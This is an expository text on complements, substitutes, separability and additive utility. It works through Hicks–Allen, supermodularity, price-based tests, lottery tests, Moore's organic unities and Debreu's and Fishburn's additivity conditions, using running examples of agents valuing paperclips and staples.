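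For many agents, the ranking of outcomes doesn't determine the sign of the interaction. One such agent ranks both heaps first, then staples alone, then paperclips alone, then nothing. The interaction is the sum of the best and worst utilities minus the sum of the middle two, and the ranking doesn't determine which sum is larger. With utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the interaction is 0. Changing the 3 to 500 makes it positive, and changing it to 2.5 makes it negative.

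The burger shopper wants burgers whether or not she has buns, so her preference for burgers is *separable*. Her preference for buns is not separable, because she wants them only if she has burgers. Beveridge and Calaway point out that a voter might rank the combinations of a new sports team and a new stadium in the same way. If the two proposals are on the ballot separately, this voter has to decide about the stadium by guessing whether the team will come. Earlier research they cite found that separate votes of this kind can produce the combination that every voter likes least.

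A third good can also reverse a preference between two others. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives the example of a commuter who would rather have a car than a bicycle if she has ten gallons of petrol, but would probably rather have the bicycle if she has none. Petrol is a complement to the car but not to the bicycle, so her ranking of the vehicles isn't separable from her supply of petrol.

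### Perfect complements

Goods are *perfect complements* when the agent can use them only in fixed proportions. The agent that wants paperclips and staples in matched pairs is an example, with $u(p, s) = \min(p, s)$. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, describe perfect complements as one end of a range. A curve through all the bundles an agent likes equally has a right-angled corner for perfect complements. The curve is a straight line for perfect substitutes, which the agent would always swap at the same rate. Most pairs of goods fall in between.

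*Fair Allocation Without Trade* (2012) defines goods in general as perfect complements if, for any two bundles, the bundle made from the smaller amount of each good is always exactly as good as the worse of the two. For example, $(4, 2)$ and $(3, 7)$ contain two and three matched pairs, and the bundle of smaller amounts, $(3, 2)$, contains two. An agent that just counted items would fail this test, because it would value the three bundles at 6, 10 and 5.

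The definition allows the required ratio of goods to vary. An agent may need one staple per paperclip for small jobs and three per paperclip for large ones, as long as each level of utility has a minimum requirement for every good. The definition uses only comparisons between bundles, so any increasing rescaling of utility doesn't affect whether goods meet it.

### Rising marginal utility

For goods that are less strictly tied together, the oldest definition comes from the economists Francis Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto. They called two goods complementary when having more of one raises the *marginal utility* of the other, meaning the utility that a little more of it adds. If utility is smooth, this means that the cross-derivative is positive:

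$$\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial p\,\partial s} > 0$$

For goods in whole units, the corresponding condition is $I > 0$ when we compare a smaller and a larger amount of each good. A function is *supermodular* if $I \geq 0$ for every pair of goods and all such amounts. *Revisiting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes* (2024) notes that the idea applies to any function, so two products can be complements in a shopper's utility but substitutes in a retailer's profits.

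However, the cross-derivative can change sign while the preferences stay the same. Three utility functions illustrate this for an agent that always has some of each good.

| Bundle (paperclips, staples) | $ps$ | $\ln p + \ln s$ | $-1/(ps)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $(2, 1)$ | 2 | 0.69 | −0.5 |
| $(1, 2)$ | 2 | 0.69 | −0.5 |
| $(2, 2)$ | 4 | 1.39 | −0.25 |
| Interaction | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
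| Cross-derivative | 1 | 0 | $-1/(p^2s^2)$ |

All three functions rise whenever the product $ps$ rises, so they rank all bundles with positive amounts of both goods the same way. But by the Edgeworth–Pareto definition, the goods are complements in the first column, independent in the second and substitutes in the third.

Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II*, rejected the definition for this reason. If $F$ is any smooth increasing rescaling, then the cross-derivative of $F(u)$ is

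$$F'(u)\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial p\,\partial s} + F''(u)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial p}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial s}.$$

The second term depends on how $F$ curves, so we can choose the curvature to give the total any sign. Pareto had shown that observed choices don't single out one utility function, but he never applied this to his own definition. The sign is fixed only when one of the goods adds nothing at the margin for the agent, because the second term is then zero. If we gradually give the burger shopper more burgers, buns go from unwelcome to welcome, so at some point an extra bun must add nothing.

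### What survives without a scale

Hicks and Allen's argument concerns one bundle at a time. Chambers and Echenique object that this leaves open whether supermodularity over a whole range of bundles has consequences for choice. One consequence is a condition that Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon identified in 1994 and called *quasisupermodularity*. If adding some goods to a bundle improves it, adding them must still improve it when the agent has more of the other goods. Likewise, an addition that does no harm must not become harmful. The person with one sheaf of papers violates this condition, because a staple helps when they have no paperclip but not when they already have one.

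Chambers and Echenique prove that when there are finitely many bundles and more is never worse, a ranking has a supermodular utility function exactly when it meets Milgrom and Shannon's condition. Any agent that strictly prefers more of every good meets this condition, so we can represent every such agent as if all its goods were complements.

Suppose we number the levels of the agent's ranking upwards from 0 and give a bundle at level $k$ a utility of $2^k$. When two bundles each have more of some good than the other, a bundle with the larger of their two amounts of every good ranks above both. Its utility is at least twice that of the better one, and so at least their total. The bundle with the smaller amount of every good has a positive utility, which makes the interaction positive. If we use $-1/2^k$ instead, the same argument in reverse makes every interaction negative, so we could equally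 represent the same agent as if all its goods were substitutes.

Chateauneuf, Vergopoulos and Zhang show in *Infinite supermodularity and preferences* that even a much stronger version of supermodularity places no further restriction on these rankings. Purchases can't be used to test for supermodularity either, because according to Chambers and Echenique, if any utility function explains what someone buys at various prices, a supermodular one does too.

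Supermodularity does affect what we can observe in purchases when combined with *concavity*, which roughly means diminishing returns. Suppose paperclips cost $2 a box and staples $1.10, and a shopper buys one box of paperclips and two of staples. Later, paperclips cost $2.10 and staples $1, and the shopper buys two boxes of paperclips and one of staples. Some concave utility function fits these purchases, and so does some supermodular one, but Chambers and Echenique show that no function with both properties does.

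1. The first time, the shopper spent 4.20 dollars. A bundle of 1.5 boxes of paperclips and one of staples would have cost 4.10, so the shopper must prefer $(1, 2)$ to $(1.5, 1)$.
2. Add half a box of paperclips to each of these bundles. If the goods are complements, the additional paperclips make the second box of staples more valuable. With diminishing returns, they also reduce the value of still more paperclips. The shopper should therefore prefer $(1.5, 2)$ to $(2, 1)$.
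3. The second time, $(1.5, 2)$ would have cost 5.15 dollars, but the shopper spent 5.20 on $(2, 1)$.

Here the shopper spent more in total and bought fewer staples, although staples had become cheaper.

### Tests based on prices

Economics textbooks usually define complements as *gross complements*, meaning that a fall in the price of one good leads people to buy more of the other. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, in *On Behavioral Complementarity and Its Implications*, defend this definition because it refers only to observable behaviour. The definition gives the same answer for all three functions in the table. An agent with any of them spends half its money on each good, so the price of staples doesn't affect how many paperclips it buys, and the two goods are on the border between gross complements and gross substitutes.

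A third good can make two complements fail the test. Chambers and colleagues take an example from Paul Samuelson's 1974 survey of the subject, in which someone takes sugar in both coffee and tea. Suppose they use two spoons in each cup of coffee and one in each cup of tea. If tea becomes cheaper and they replace ten cups of coffee with ten of tea, they use 10 spoons of sugar instead of 20. Tea and sugar fail the test because cheaper tea has reduced demand for sugar, even though this person always takes sugar in tea.

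Whether two goods look like complements can also depend on which price changes. Suppose an agent has 20 dollars to spend and its utility is $\ln(p-2) + \ln(s+2)$, where $p$ is the number of paperclips and $s$ the number of staples. When both goods cost 1 dollar, it buys 12 paperclips and 8 staples. If the price of paperclips rises to 2 dollars, it buys 7 staples, so the goods look like complements. If the price of staples rises to 2 dollars instead, it buys 13 paperclips, so they look like substitutes. The utility is additive, so its cross-derivative is zero throughout. Chambers and colleagues deal with such cases by counting two goods as complements only if raising the price of each reduces demand for the other.

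The asymmetry arises because a higher price also makes the agent poorer. Hicks and Allen removed this effect by imagining that when staples become more expensive, the agent receives just enough money to stay as well off as before. Paperclips and staples are complements in their sense if the agent then buys fewer paperclips. This definition gives the same answer whichever price changes, but it implies that two goods can never be complements if they are the only goods the agent buys.

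Suppose that paperclips and staples are the only goods, the agent wants both, and the price of staples rises while the agent's utility is held fixed. Its original bundle was the cheapest way to reach that utility. An equally good bundle with more staples cost at least as much before, and the price rise adds more to its cost than to the original's, so the agent doesn't buy more staples. If it buys fewer, it must buy more paperclips to be equally well off, which makes the goods substitutes. If they are perfect complements, it keeps the original bundle.

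When there is a third good, a rise in the price of one complement can reduce the amount the agent buys of both, even if it gets enough extra money to keep its utility the same. Suppose utility is the number of paperclip-and-staple pairs multiplied by the number of metres of string. Paperclips and staples cost 1 dollar each and string costs 2 dollars a metre, so with 40 dollars the agent buys 10 pairs and 10 metres, for a utility of 100. If the price of staples rises to 7 dollars, a pair costs 8 dollars, and the cheapest way to keep a utility of 100 is to buy 5 pairs and 20 metres, which takes another 40 dollars. The agent now buys half as many paperclips, although their price hasn't changed, and replaces the lost pairs with string.

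The two-good result conflicts with the ordinary idea of a complement, since an agent that owned only paperclips and staples could still want them together. Chambers and colleagues count this against the compensated definition and add that we rarely observe compensated price changes. However, the compensated definition gives a symmetric answer for any number of goods and doesn't depend on the choice of utility function.

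### A scale in money

Samuelson suggested another approach, keeping the Edgeworth–Pareto definition but applying it to a utility function whose scale has a meaning. One of his proposals was to measure utility in money. If an agent would pay $1 for the paperclips, $2 for the staples and $5 for both, the two heaps are worth $2 more together than separately. This is simplest when each extra dollar adds the same amount of utility, whatever else the agent has. In that case, the compensated test, with money as the third good, agrees with the sign of the cross-derivative.

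Chambers and Echenique mention a model of marriage by Gary Becker in which the scale matters in a similar way. Each couple produces a surplus that depends on a characteristic such as height. Suppose the surplus is 1 for two short people, 2 for a tall and a short person, and 4 for two tall people. With two tall and two short people, matching by similar height produces a total of 5, while two mixed couples produce 4. Replacing the surpluses with their logarithms would make the totals equal, but we can't do this because the couples have actual amounts to divide.

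### Two coin flips

Samuelson also proposed using the utilities that explain an agent's choices between lotteries. If the agent maximizes expected utility, we can find the sign of the interaction by offering it a choice between two coin flips.

| Flip | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together | both heaps | neither heap |
| Apart | paperclips only | staples only |

Each flip gives a 50% chance of paperclips and a 50% chance of staples. They differ only in whether the two goods arrive together. The expected utility of "together" minus that of "apart" is

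$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[u(\text{both}) + u(\text{neither})\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[u(\text{paperclips only}) + u(\text{staples only})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}I.$$

The agent therefore prefers "together" if the interaction is positive, prefers "apart" if it is negative, and is indifferent if it is zero. We can still change the zero and the unit of these utilities without affecting the interaction's sign.

For example, the agent whose utilities we calibrated earlier assigns 0.1 to paperclips alone. If it also assigns 0.1 to staples alone, the "together" flip has an expected utility of 0.5 and the "apart" flip only 0.1. For the agent that counts heaps, both flips have an expected utility of 0.5, so it is indifferent between them.

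The economist Scott Richard used this kind of choice in 1975 to extend risk aversion to several goods. He called an agent *multivariate risk averse* if it prefers a mixture of good and bad to an even chance of all good or all bad, which corresponds to a negative cross-derivative. Meyer explains in *Interdependence in Multivariate Distributions* that additive utility in general can't express such a preference because its expected value depends only on the separate chances of getting each amount of each good, so correlation between the goods makes no difference.

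For two goods, the result extends well beyond coin flips. Suppose two lotteries give the same chances for each good taken separately, and the first is at least as likely as the second to give low amounts of both, whatever cutoff for "low" we choose for each good. Then every agent with a supermodular utility function finds the first lottery at least as good. Conversely, if all such agents do, the first lottery must have this property. Meyer and Strulovici (2011), in *Increasing Interdependence of Multivariate Distributions*, credit versions of this result to Larry Epstein and Stephen Tanny, among others.

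The theorem also applies to inequality. Suppose half of a population is rich and half is healthy. The same half may be both rich and healthy while the other half is poor and ill, or one half may be rich and ill while the other is poor and healthy. Someone who judges society by adding a score for income to a score for health will find the two situations equally good. Anyone who thinks the first is worse needs a measure of welfare in which the interaction between income and health is negative.

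The meaning of "more correlated" is less clear with three or more goods. Two goods can be perfectly opposed, so that the agent gets one exactly when it doesn't get the other, but three goods can't all be opposed to each other this way. Meyer and Strulovici compare five definitions of greater interdependence that are equivalent for two goods and find that all five differ with four or more goods.

### Complementarity or caution

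Preferences over the coin flips give the interaction a definite sign, but the sign partly reflects the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose three agents maximize the expected value of $ps$, $\ln p + \ln s$ and $-1/(ps)$, respectively. They would buy the same bundles at any prices. Suppose each can choose a coin flip between $(2, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$ or one between $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. The first agent prefers the first flip, the second agent is indifferent, and the third agent prefers the second flip. The third agent may want to use the goods together just as much as the first agent does but be more afraid of ending up with little of both.

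Perfect complements are an exception, because their interaction can't be negative however cautious the agent is. Whatever increasing function we apply to $\min(p, s)$, the bundle with the smaller amounts is as good as the worse of the two original bundles, and the bundle with the larger amounts is at least as good as the better one.

The test also fails if the agent doesn't maximize expected utility. Suppose Buchak's risk-weighted agent has $r(p) = p^2$, and its utility is the number of heaps it has. This utility is additive, but the agent values "together" at $0.5^2 \times 2 = 0.5$ and "apart" at 1, because "apart" always gives it one heap. If we assumed that it maximized expected utility, we would wrongly conclude that it treats paperclips and staples as substitutes.

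### Organic unities and the additive fallacy

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore similarly argued that the moral value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes *organic unities*. His best-known example is the awareness of a beautiful object. He thought that a beautiful object nobody perceives and awareness by itself each have little value, but that a person's awareness of beauty is very good. If we count the absence of both as zero, the interaction between them is, on his view, large and positive.

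In his 1988 article *The Additive Fallacy*, Shelly Kagan criticized a related assumption, that each factor adds a fixed amount to the moral status of an act. Philosophers often rely on this assumption when they test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. For example, if killing an innocent person seems worse than letting one die in otherwise identical circumstances, they may conclude that killing is always worse than letting die, other things being equal. But killing an attacker in self-defence may be no worse than letting the attacker die.

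Suppose we assign −10 to killing an innocent person, −4 to letting one die, and 0 to both killing the attacker and letting the attacker die. The difference between killing and letting die is then 6 for the innocent person and 0 for the attacker. We couldn't have learned this from the first pair alone. A philosopher who relies on one pair assumes that the interaction is zero, just as a reader of the paperclips comment might fill in the missing outcome without noticing.

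One reply is that the parts keep their value and the combination adds a further value of its own. Moore himself held a view of this kind. With the value of "neither" set at zero, it amounts to writing

$$u(\text{both}) = u(\text{paperclips only}) + u(\text{staples only}) + I$$

and treating $I$ as the value of having the two together. This is always possible, so it can't show that Kagan was wrong about the original factors. It makes the sum work by adding combinations to the list of things with value. With ten factors, there are 1,013 combinations of two or more, and each might need its own term. A comparison of two cases then tells us the effect of a factor only in the presence of whichever other factors the cases share.

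Another view is that a part's value changes when it enters the whole. Suppose someone takes pleasure in another person's pain. On Moore's view, the pleasure is still good in itself, but its combination with cruelty is bad enough to outweigh it. On the alternative view, cruel pleasure isn't good at all. Both accounts can give every whole the same value, so we can't choose between them by asking which wholes are better. But they may have different implications for how we should feel. Even if deserved punishment is good overall, there is something to regret in it if pain is always bad in itself, but not if pain stops being bad when someone deserves it.

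## Fungible and additive utility: definitions and tests

A sum with a separate term for every combination of goods can fit any values, so it doesn't restrict an agent's preferences. Sums with only one term per good are much more restrictive. We can arrange utility functions over paperclips and staples in four classes, each containing the one above it.

| Class | Form of $u(p, s)$ | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
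| Linear | $ap + bs$ | $2p + s$ |
| Additive | $f(p) + g(s)$ | $\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{s}$ |
| Separable | $F(f(p), g(s))$, with $F$ increasing in both | $p + \sqrt{ps}$ |
| Unrestricted | any function | $\min(p, s)$ |

Utilities for sure outcomes only tell us how the outcomes are ranked, so we should classify rankings rather than formulas. A ranking is linear if at least one of the utility functions that represent it is linear, and the other classes are defined the same way. For example, $(2p + s)^2$ isn't a linear formula, but it gives the same ranking as $2p + s$.

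An agent with a linear ranking exchanges goods at the same rate whatever it already has. For example, if its utility from $p$ paperclips and $s$ staples is $2p + s$, it is always willing to swap one paperclip for two staples. Conversely, if the exchange rate never changes, equally good bundles lie on parallel straight lines, so a linear utility function can represent the ranking.

Root and Sadler (2026), in *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, prove a related result about games in which a player's best action depends on what others do. For example, how much a student should study might depend on how much each friend studies. Suppose an extra hour from one friend always affects the student's preferences about their own studying as much as some fixed number of hours from another. Given continuity and a form of separability, a utility function that is linear in the friends' hours then fits those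 preferences. But the function may misrepresent how the student feels about the friends' studying. In one of the paper's examples, the player benefits when others do more, but the linear function gives the player a lower utility.

The additive example in the table isn't linear. It gives the bundles $(4, 1)$, $(1, 4)$ and $(9, 0)$ the same utility, 3. A linear function would have to give the two goods equal weight for the first two bundles to tie, but it would then rank $(9, 0)$ above them.

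In the separable example, we suppose the agent always has some paperclips. It then always wants more of each good, so it ranks amounts of either good the same way however much it has of the other. The last example doesn't have this property. If an agent that wants matched pairs has one staple, it doesn't care whether it has one paperclip or two, but if it has two staples, it prefers two paperclips.

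This definition takes the ranking of a good from the ranking of whole bundles. Weirich (2015), in *Separability*, instead requires the ranking of bundles to agree with a ranking of the good by itself. For example, someone might prefer less pepper when tasting it alone, but prefer two dashes to one on both a carrot salad and a beet salad. The preference is the same for both salads, so pepper is separable from the choice of salad by the first definition but not by Weirich's. He wants to use separability to simplify decisions, and the first definition doesn't help with that because it requires us to rank whole meals first.

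Additivity saves even more work. In Fishburn's example, ten goods that each come in ten amounts make 10 billion possible bundles, but an additive utility function needs only 100 numbers. He warns that additive utilities may not exist even where they would be convenient, so we need a way to test for them.

### Three or more goods

Gerard Debreu published the main test in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (republished in 2013). Suppose an agent has a continuous preference ordering over bundles of three or more goods, the amount of each good can vary over an unbroken range, and for each good, changing that good alone sometimes makes a bundle better or worse. The ordering then has an additive utility function exactly when every *group* of goods is separable from the rest.

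An additive utility function requires more than each good being separable by itself. A decision theory textbook chapter, also called *Separability*, gives the example of someone looking for a flat. At a rent of 500 pounds, this person prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 at the beach. At 400 pounds, they prefer the smaller flat at the beach. They may still always prefer lower rent and more space, and prefer the same location at any given size and rent. But their ranking of combinations of size and location depends on the rent, so no additive utility function fits.

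One direction of Debreu's theorem is easy to prove. If utility is additive and two bundles contain the same amounts of some goods, those goods add the same terms to both utilities. The terms cancel, so they can't affect which bundle is better. The converse is harder to prove, and it is false for two goods.

### Two goods and double cancellation

With only two goods, the groups we have to check are the single goods. Any agent that always wants more of both passes, including the one with utility $p + \sqrt{ps}$. Debreu therefore needed a further condition, called *double cancellation*. To derive it, suppose that utility is $f(p) + g(s)$ and that the agent finds $(p_1, s_1)$ at least as good as $(p_2, s_2)$, and $(p_2, s_3)$ at least as good as $(p_3, s_1)$. Then

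$$f(p_1) + g(s_1) \geq f(p_2) + g(s_2)$$

$$f(p_2) + g(s_3) \geq f(p_3) + g(s_1).$$

When we add the two inequalities, $f(p_2)$ and $g(s_1)$ appear on both sides. Cancelling them leaves

$$f(p_1) + g(s_3) \geq f(p_3) + g(s_2),$$

so the agent must find $(p_1, s_3)$ at least as good as $(p_3, s_2)$. Debreu proved that for two goods and a continuous ranking in which each good is separable, this condition is also sufficient.

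The agent with utility $p + \sqrt{ps}$ fails it:

- $(1, 25)$ and $(4, 1)$ tie, because both have a utility of 6.
- $(4, 100)$ and $(9, 25)$ tie, because both have a utility of 24.
- Double cancellation therefore requires $(1, 100)$ and $(9, 1)$ to tie, but their utilities are 11 and 12.

The argument uses only the two ties and the strict preference, so replacing the formula with another function that represents the same ranking wouldn't change the conclusion.

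A third good makes double cancellation unnecessary because the agent can use it to measure changes in the other two. Suppose the agent also has plenty of string and every group of the three goods is separable. Let $L$ be the length of string it would give up to go from 1 paperclip to 4. Since paperclips and string form a separable group, $L$ doesn't depend on the number of staples. Suppose also that the first two ties above hold.

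1. $(4, 25)$ with $L$ less string is as good as $(1, 25)$, which is as good as $(4, 1)$. The agent would therefore also give up $L$ to go from 1 staple to 25. Since staples and string form a separable group, this is true for any number of paperclips.
2. $(1, 100)$ is as good as $(4, 100)$ with $L$ less string.
3. $(4, 100)$ ties with $(9, 25)$, and they still tie if the agent has $L$ less string with each.
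4. By step 1, $(9, 25)$ with $L$ less string is as good as $(9, 1)$.

So $(1, 100)$ ties with $(9, 1)$, as double cancellation requires. Suppose instead that an agent's utility is $p + \sqrt{ps}$ plus the number of metres of string. It would give up at most 8 metres of string to go from 1 paperclip to 4 if it had 25 staples, but up to 13 metres if it had 100. How it ranks combinations of paperclips and string depends on how many staples it has, so Debreu's condition for three goods rules out an additive utility function.

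The two-good condition also has a geometric interpretation. On a graph with paperclips on one axis and staples on the other, we can draw curves that join equally good bundles. If utility is $f(p) + g(s)$, we can stretch the axes to show $f(p)$ and $g(s)$, and the curves become parallel straight lines. Plotting square roots does this for $\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{s}$, but no stretching of the two axes straightens all the curves at once for $p + \sqrt{ps}$. Debreu based his results on a theorem about three families of parallel lines, which here are the vertical lines, the horizontal lines and the straightened curves. He credits the theorem to G. Thomsen, who first proved it for smooth curves.

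### The exchange-rate test

Checking double cancellation for every set of bundles could take forever, so Bergstrom suggests a calculus test. Let $u_p$ and $u_s$ be the marginal utilities of paperclips and staples, and suppose that both are positive. Their ratio $u_p/u_s$ is the agent's exchange rate, the number of staples it would give up per paperclip for a small increase in paperclips. If $u$ is any smooth increasing rescaling of $f(p) + g(s)$, the rescaling affects both marginal utilities by the same factor, so

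$$\frac{u_p}{u_s} = \frac{f'(p)}{g'(s)} \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\frac{u_p}{u_s} = \ln f'(p) - \ln g'(s).$$

Each term in the logarithm depends on only one good, so its cross-derivative is zero:

$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial p\,\partial s}\ln\frac{u_p}{u_s} = 0.$$

Bergstrom's exercise covers this direction, but the converse also holds for smooth functions on a rectangular range of amounts. If the cross-derivative is zero everywhere, the exchange rate is a function of $p$ divided by a function of $s$. Integrating these two functions gives an $f$ and a $g$ whose sum has the same exchange rate at every bundle, and therefore ranks bundles the same way.

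The function $ps$ passes, as expected, because $\ln p + \ln s$ gives the same ranking. Its exchange rate is $s/p$, whose logarithm is $\ln s - \ln p$. Bergstrom's example of hidden additivity has the form $1 + p + s + ps$, which equals $(1 + p)(1 + s)$, so its logarithm is additive.

For $p + \sqrt{ps}$, the exchange rate is $s/p + 2\sqrt{s/p}$. The cross-derivative of its logarithm is $-1/18$ at $(1, 1)$ and negative at every bundle with positive amounts of both goods. We can also see the failure without derivatives. If an exchange rate is a function of $p$ divided by a function of $s$, then for any four bundles at the corners of a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, the product of the rates at one pair of opposite corners equals the product at the other pair.

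| Bundle | Exchange rate for $ps$ | Exchange rate for $p + \sqrt{ps}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 3 |
| $(4, 4)$ | 1 | 3 |
| $(4, 1)$ | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| $(1, 4)$ | 4 | 8 |

For $ps$, both products are 1. For $p + \sqrt{ps}$, the first two rates multiply to 9 and the last two to 10.

### Goods in whole units

Debreu's theorem and the calculus test both need amounts that can vary continuously. Fishburn gives a small example in whole units, with 1, 2 or 3 of the first good ($p$) and 1, 3 or 5 of the second ($s$). The agent's utility is $ps + p^s$, so it always wants more of either good. The bundles $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ tie at 4, and $(1, 5)$ and $(3, 1)$ tie at 6. By double cancellation, $(2, 5)$ and $(3, 3)$ should also tie, but their utilities are 42 and 36.

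With finitely many bundles, double cancellation is necessary for additive utility but may not be sufficient. The exact condition concerns lists of comparisons in which the left bundle is always at least as good as the right one, and each amount of each good appears equally often on the left and on the right. If utility is additive, the two sides of such a list have the same total utility, so none of the preferences can be strict. Fishburn shows that an additive utility function exists exactly when no such list contains a strict preference.

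These lists can get long. According to *Notes on Separability of Preferences* (2026), if each good is simply present or absent, separability of every group guarantees additive utility for up to four goods. It fails for five. The counterexample is a separable ranking of the combinations of five items, A to E, that includes these preferences:

| Preferred | Over |
| --- | --- |
| B, C and E | A and D |
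| A and E | B and C |
| C and D | B and E |
| B | C and E |

Each column contains A and D once and the other three items twice. Additive values would therefore give the columns the same total, which is impossible if every row is a strict preference. Fishburn reports that no fixed length of list is enough to test all finite cases, and Root and Sadler find the same for their games. Fishburn advises searching deliberately for a violation. Failing to find one makes additivity more credible but doesn't prove it.

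### A scale without lotteries

An additive utility function can be rescaled in far fewer ways than an ordinal one. Under Debreu's conditions, if $f(p) + g(s)$ represents a ranking, every other additive representation comes from multiplying $f$ and $g$ by the same positive number and adding constants. Bergstrom gives a short proof for smooth functions. If a rescaling $F$ of $f(p) + g(s)$ is also additive, its cross-derivative, $F''f'g'$, must be zero. When both goods always have positive marginal utility, $F''$ must be zero, so $F$ is a straight line.

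This makes some comparisons of utility differences meaningful. For an agent whose ranking depends on $ps$, the additive function is $\ln p + \ln s$, and going from 1 paperclip to 2 adds as much utility as going from 2 to 4. The agent would give up half its staples for either change. The textbook chapter *Separability* suggests using this scale to answer economists who think that only the order of utilities is meaningful. If rational people's basic preferences must be separable, there is a natural scale on which those preferences add up.

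This answer depends on a strong view of rationality. The scale also need not explain an agent's attitude to risk. Root and Sadler note that the additive utility they derive generally differs from von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

### Additive utility under risk

The agent that maximizes the *expected* value of $ps$ has an additive ranking of sure bundles, but in the coin-flip test it prefers to get the two goods together.

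Suppose that an agent maximizes expected utility and that every combination of amounts is possible. Fishburn proves that the agent's utility is additive exactly when it is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each amount of each good the same probability. This condition means that the agent doesn't care how the amounts of different goods are correlated.

We already know that additive utility ignores correlation. For the converse, choose any reference bundle $(p_0, s_0)$. A coin flip between $(p, s)$ and $(p_0, s_0)$ gives each good the same probabilities as a coin flip between $(p, s_0)$ and $(p_0, s)$. If the agent is indifferent between them,

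$$u(p, s) = u(p, s_0) + \big[u(p_0, s) - u(p_0, s_0)\big].$$

The first term depends only on paperclips and the bracket only on staples, so utility is additive. The proof uses only 50/50 lotteries, so we don't need to test more complicated ones.

That is no longer true if some combinations are impossible. Suppose the only available bundles are $(0, 0)$, $(1, 1)$, $(2, 2)$, $(0, 1)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 0)$. No four of these form a rectangle, so we can't set up the pair of coin flips. But a lottery with equal chances of the first three bundles gives each amount of each good the same probability as a lottery with equal chances of the last three, so an agent with additive utility must be indifferent between them.

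Fishburn uses two years of income to illustrate how demanding the condition is. One gamble gives an even chance of 5,000 dollars in both years or 100,000 dollars in both. The other gives an even chance of 5,000 dollars in the first year and 100,000 in the second, or the reverse. Each year's probabilities are the same in both gambles, but Fishburn suspects many people would prefer the second, which never leaves them poor for two years. He thinks the condition may be more reasonable when the goods are of different kinds.

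### The multiplicative form

In their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa use a weaker condition, called *mutual utility independence*, that allows goods to interact. When the number of staples is fixed, the agent's ranking of lotteries over paperclips must not depend on what that number is, and the same must hold with staples and paperclips swapped.

Suppose that each good has a worst and a best amount. Let $v(p)$ and $w(s)$ be the agent's utilities for the two goods, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the utility of the whole bundle also run from 0 to 1. The condition then implies that

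$$u(p, s) = k_p\,v(p) + k_s\,w(s) + (1 - k_p - k_s)\,v(p)\,w(s).$$

The weight $k_p$ is the utility of having the best amount of paperclips and the worst amount of staples, and $k_s$ is the utility of the reverse.

The formula can be derived by fixing the number of staples. The agent's preferences over paperclip lotteries then determine its utilities except for the zero and the unit, so utility must be a linear function of $v(p)$. When $v(p) = 0$, utility is $k_s w(s)$. When $v(p) = 1$, utility must rise linearly from $k_p$ to 1 as $w(s)$ goes from 0 to 1, so it is $k_p + (1 - k_p)w(s)$. The line through these two values is the formula above.

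If both weights are 0.3, the interaction term has a coefficient of 0.4.

| $v(p)$ | $w(s)$ | From paperclips | From staples | From the interaction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |

With the best amounts of both goods, the interaction contributes 0.4 of the total utility of 1. At the halfway levels, it contributes only a quarter of the smaller total. If the two weights added up to 1, the interaction would be zero and utility would be additive. If they added up to more than 1, the interaction would be negative, and each good would be worth less to an agent that already had the other.

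The form gets its name from another way of writing it. With both weights at 0.3,

$$1 + \tfrac{40}{9}\,u(p, s) = \big(1 + \tfrac{4}{3}v(p)\big)\big(1 + \tfrac{4}{3}w(s)\big).$$

The logarithm of the right side is a sum of one function per good, so this agent's ranking of sure bundles is additive, even though its utility for lotteries isn't. Someone who watched it choose only between sure bundles would have no evidence of the interaction.

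Some interactions don't fit the multiplicative form. If an agent wants matched pairs of paperclips and staples, its ranking of different numbers of paperclips depends on how many staples it has, even when no risk is involved, so its preferences don't meet Keeney and Raiffa's condition.

### Counting goods as pairs

The utility function $\min(p, s)$ therefore isn't linear, additive or separable in paperclips and staples. But it equals the number of paperclip-and-staple pairs, so it is linear in pairs. We can describe the bundle $(4, 1)$ as one pair and three loose paperclips, and give each pair a utility of 1 and each loose item 0. The agent then seems to have fungible utility.

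If anything can count as a good, we can make any utility function $u$ linear in goods by inventing a good called "satisfaction" whose amount in each bundle is $u$. We would then learn nothing about an agent from being told that its utility is fungible, just as we learn nothing about its behaviour from being told that it maximizes some function of whole histories.

Whether an additive utility function is also linear depends on how we measure each good. If an agent values square sheets of paper in proportion to their area, its utility is linear in area but not in side length, and either measurement is reasonable. Any additive utility function becomes linear if we measure each good by the utility it adds. Whether a utility function is additive at all depends less on measurement. We can't make $\min(p, s)$ additive by changing how we measure paperclips and staples separately, only by using a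 measure that combines the two.

Pairs of one paperclip and one staple don't behave like an ordinary good. If one person has 2 kilograms of sugar and another has 3, together they have 5. But if one person has three paperclips and another has three staples, neither has any pairs, and together they have three. The number of pairs in a collection depends on what else is in it, so counting pairs still involves the interaction between paperclips and staples. Pairs would be an ordinary good if each one came in a sealed packet that nobody could open.

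The amounts of the new goods also can't vary independently, because no bundle contains both a loose paperclip and a loose staple, since the two would make a pair. Debreu's theorem assumes that the agent ranks every combination of amounts, so we can't use it to test whether utility is additive in pairs and loose items.

The textbook chapter *Separability* gives a reason to count the goods differently anyway. If someone basically desires happiness, more happiness should be an improvement whenever everything else they care about stays the same. So if an agent's preferences over some list of goods aren't separable, the list may leave out what the agent basically wants. This fits the agent with paperclips and staples well, because it may want neither good for its own sake and care only about having pairs.

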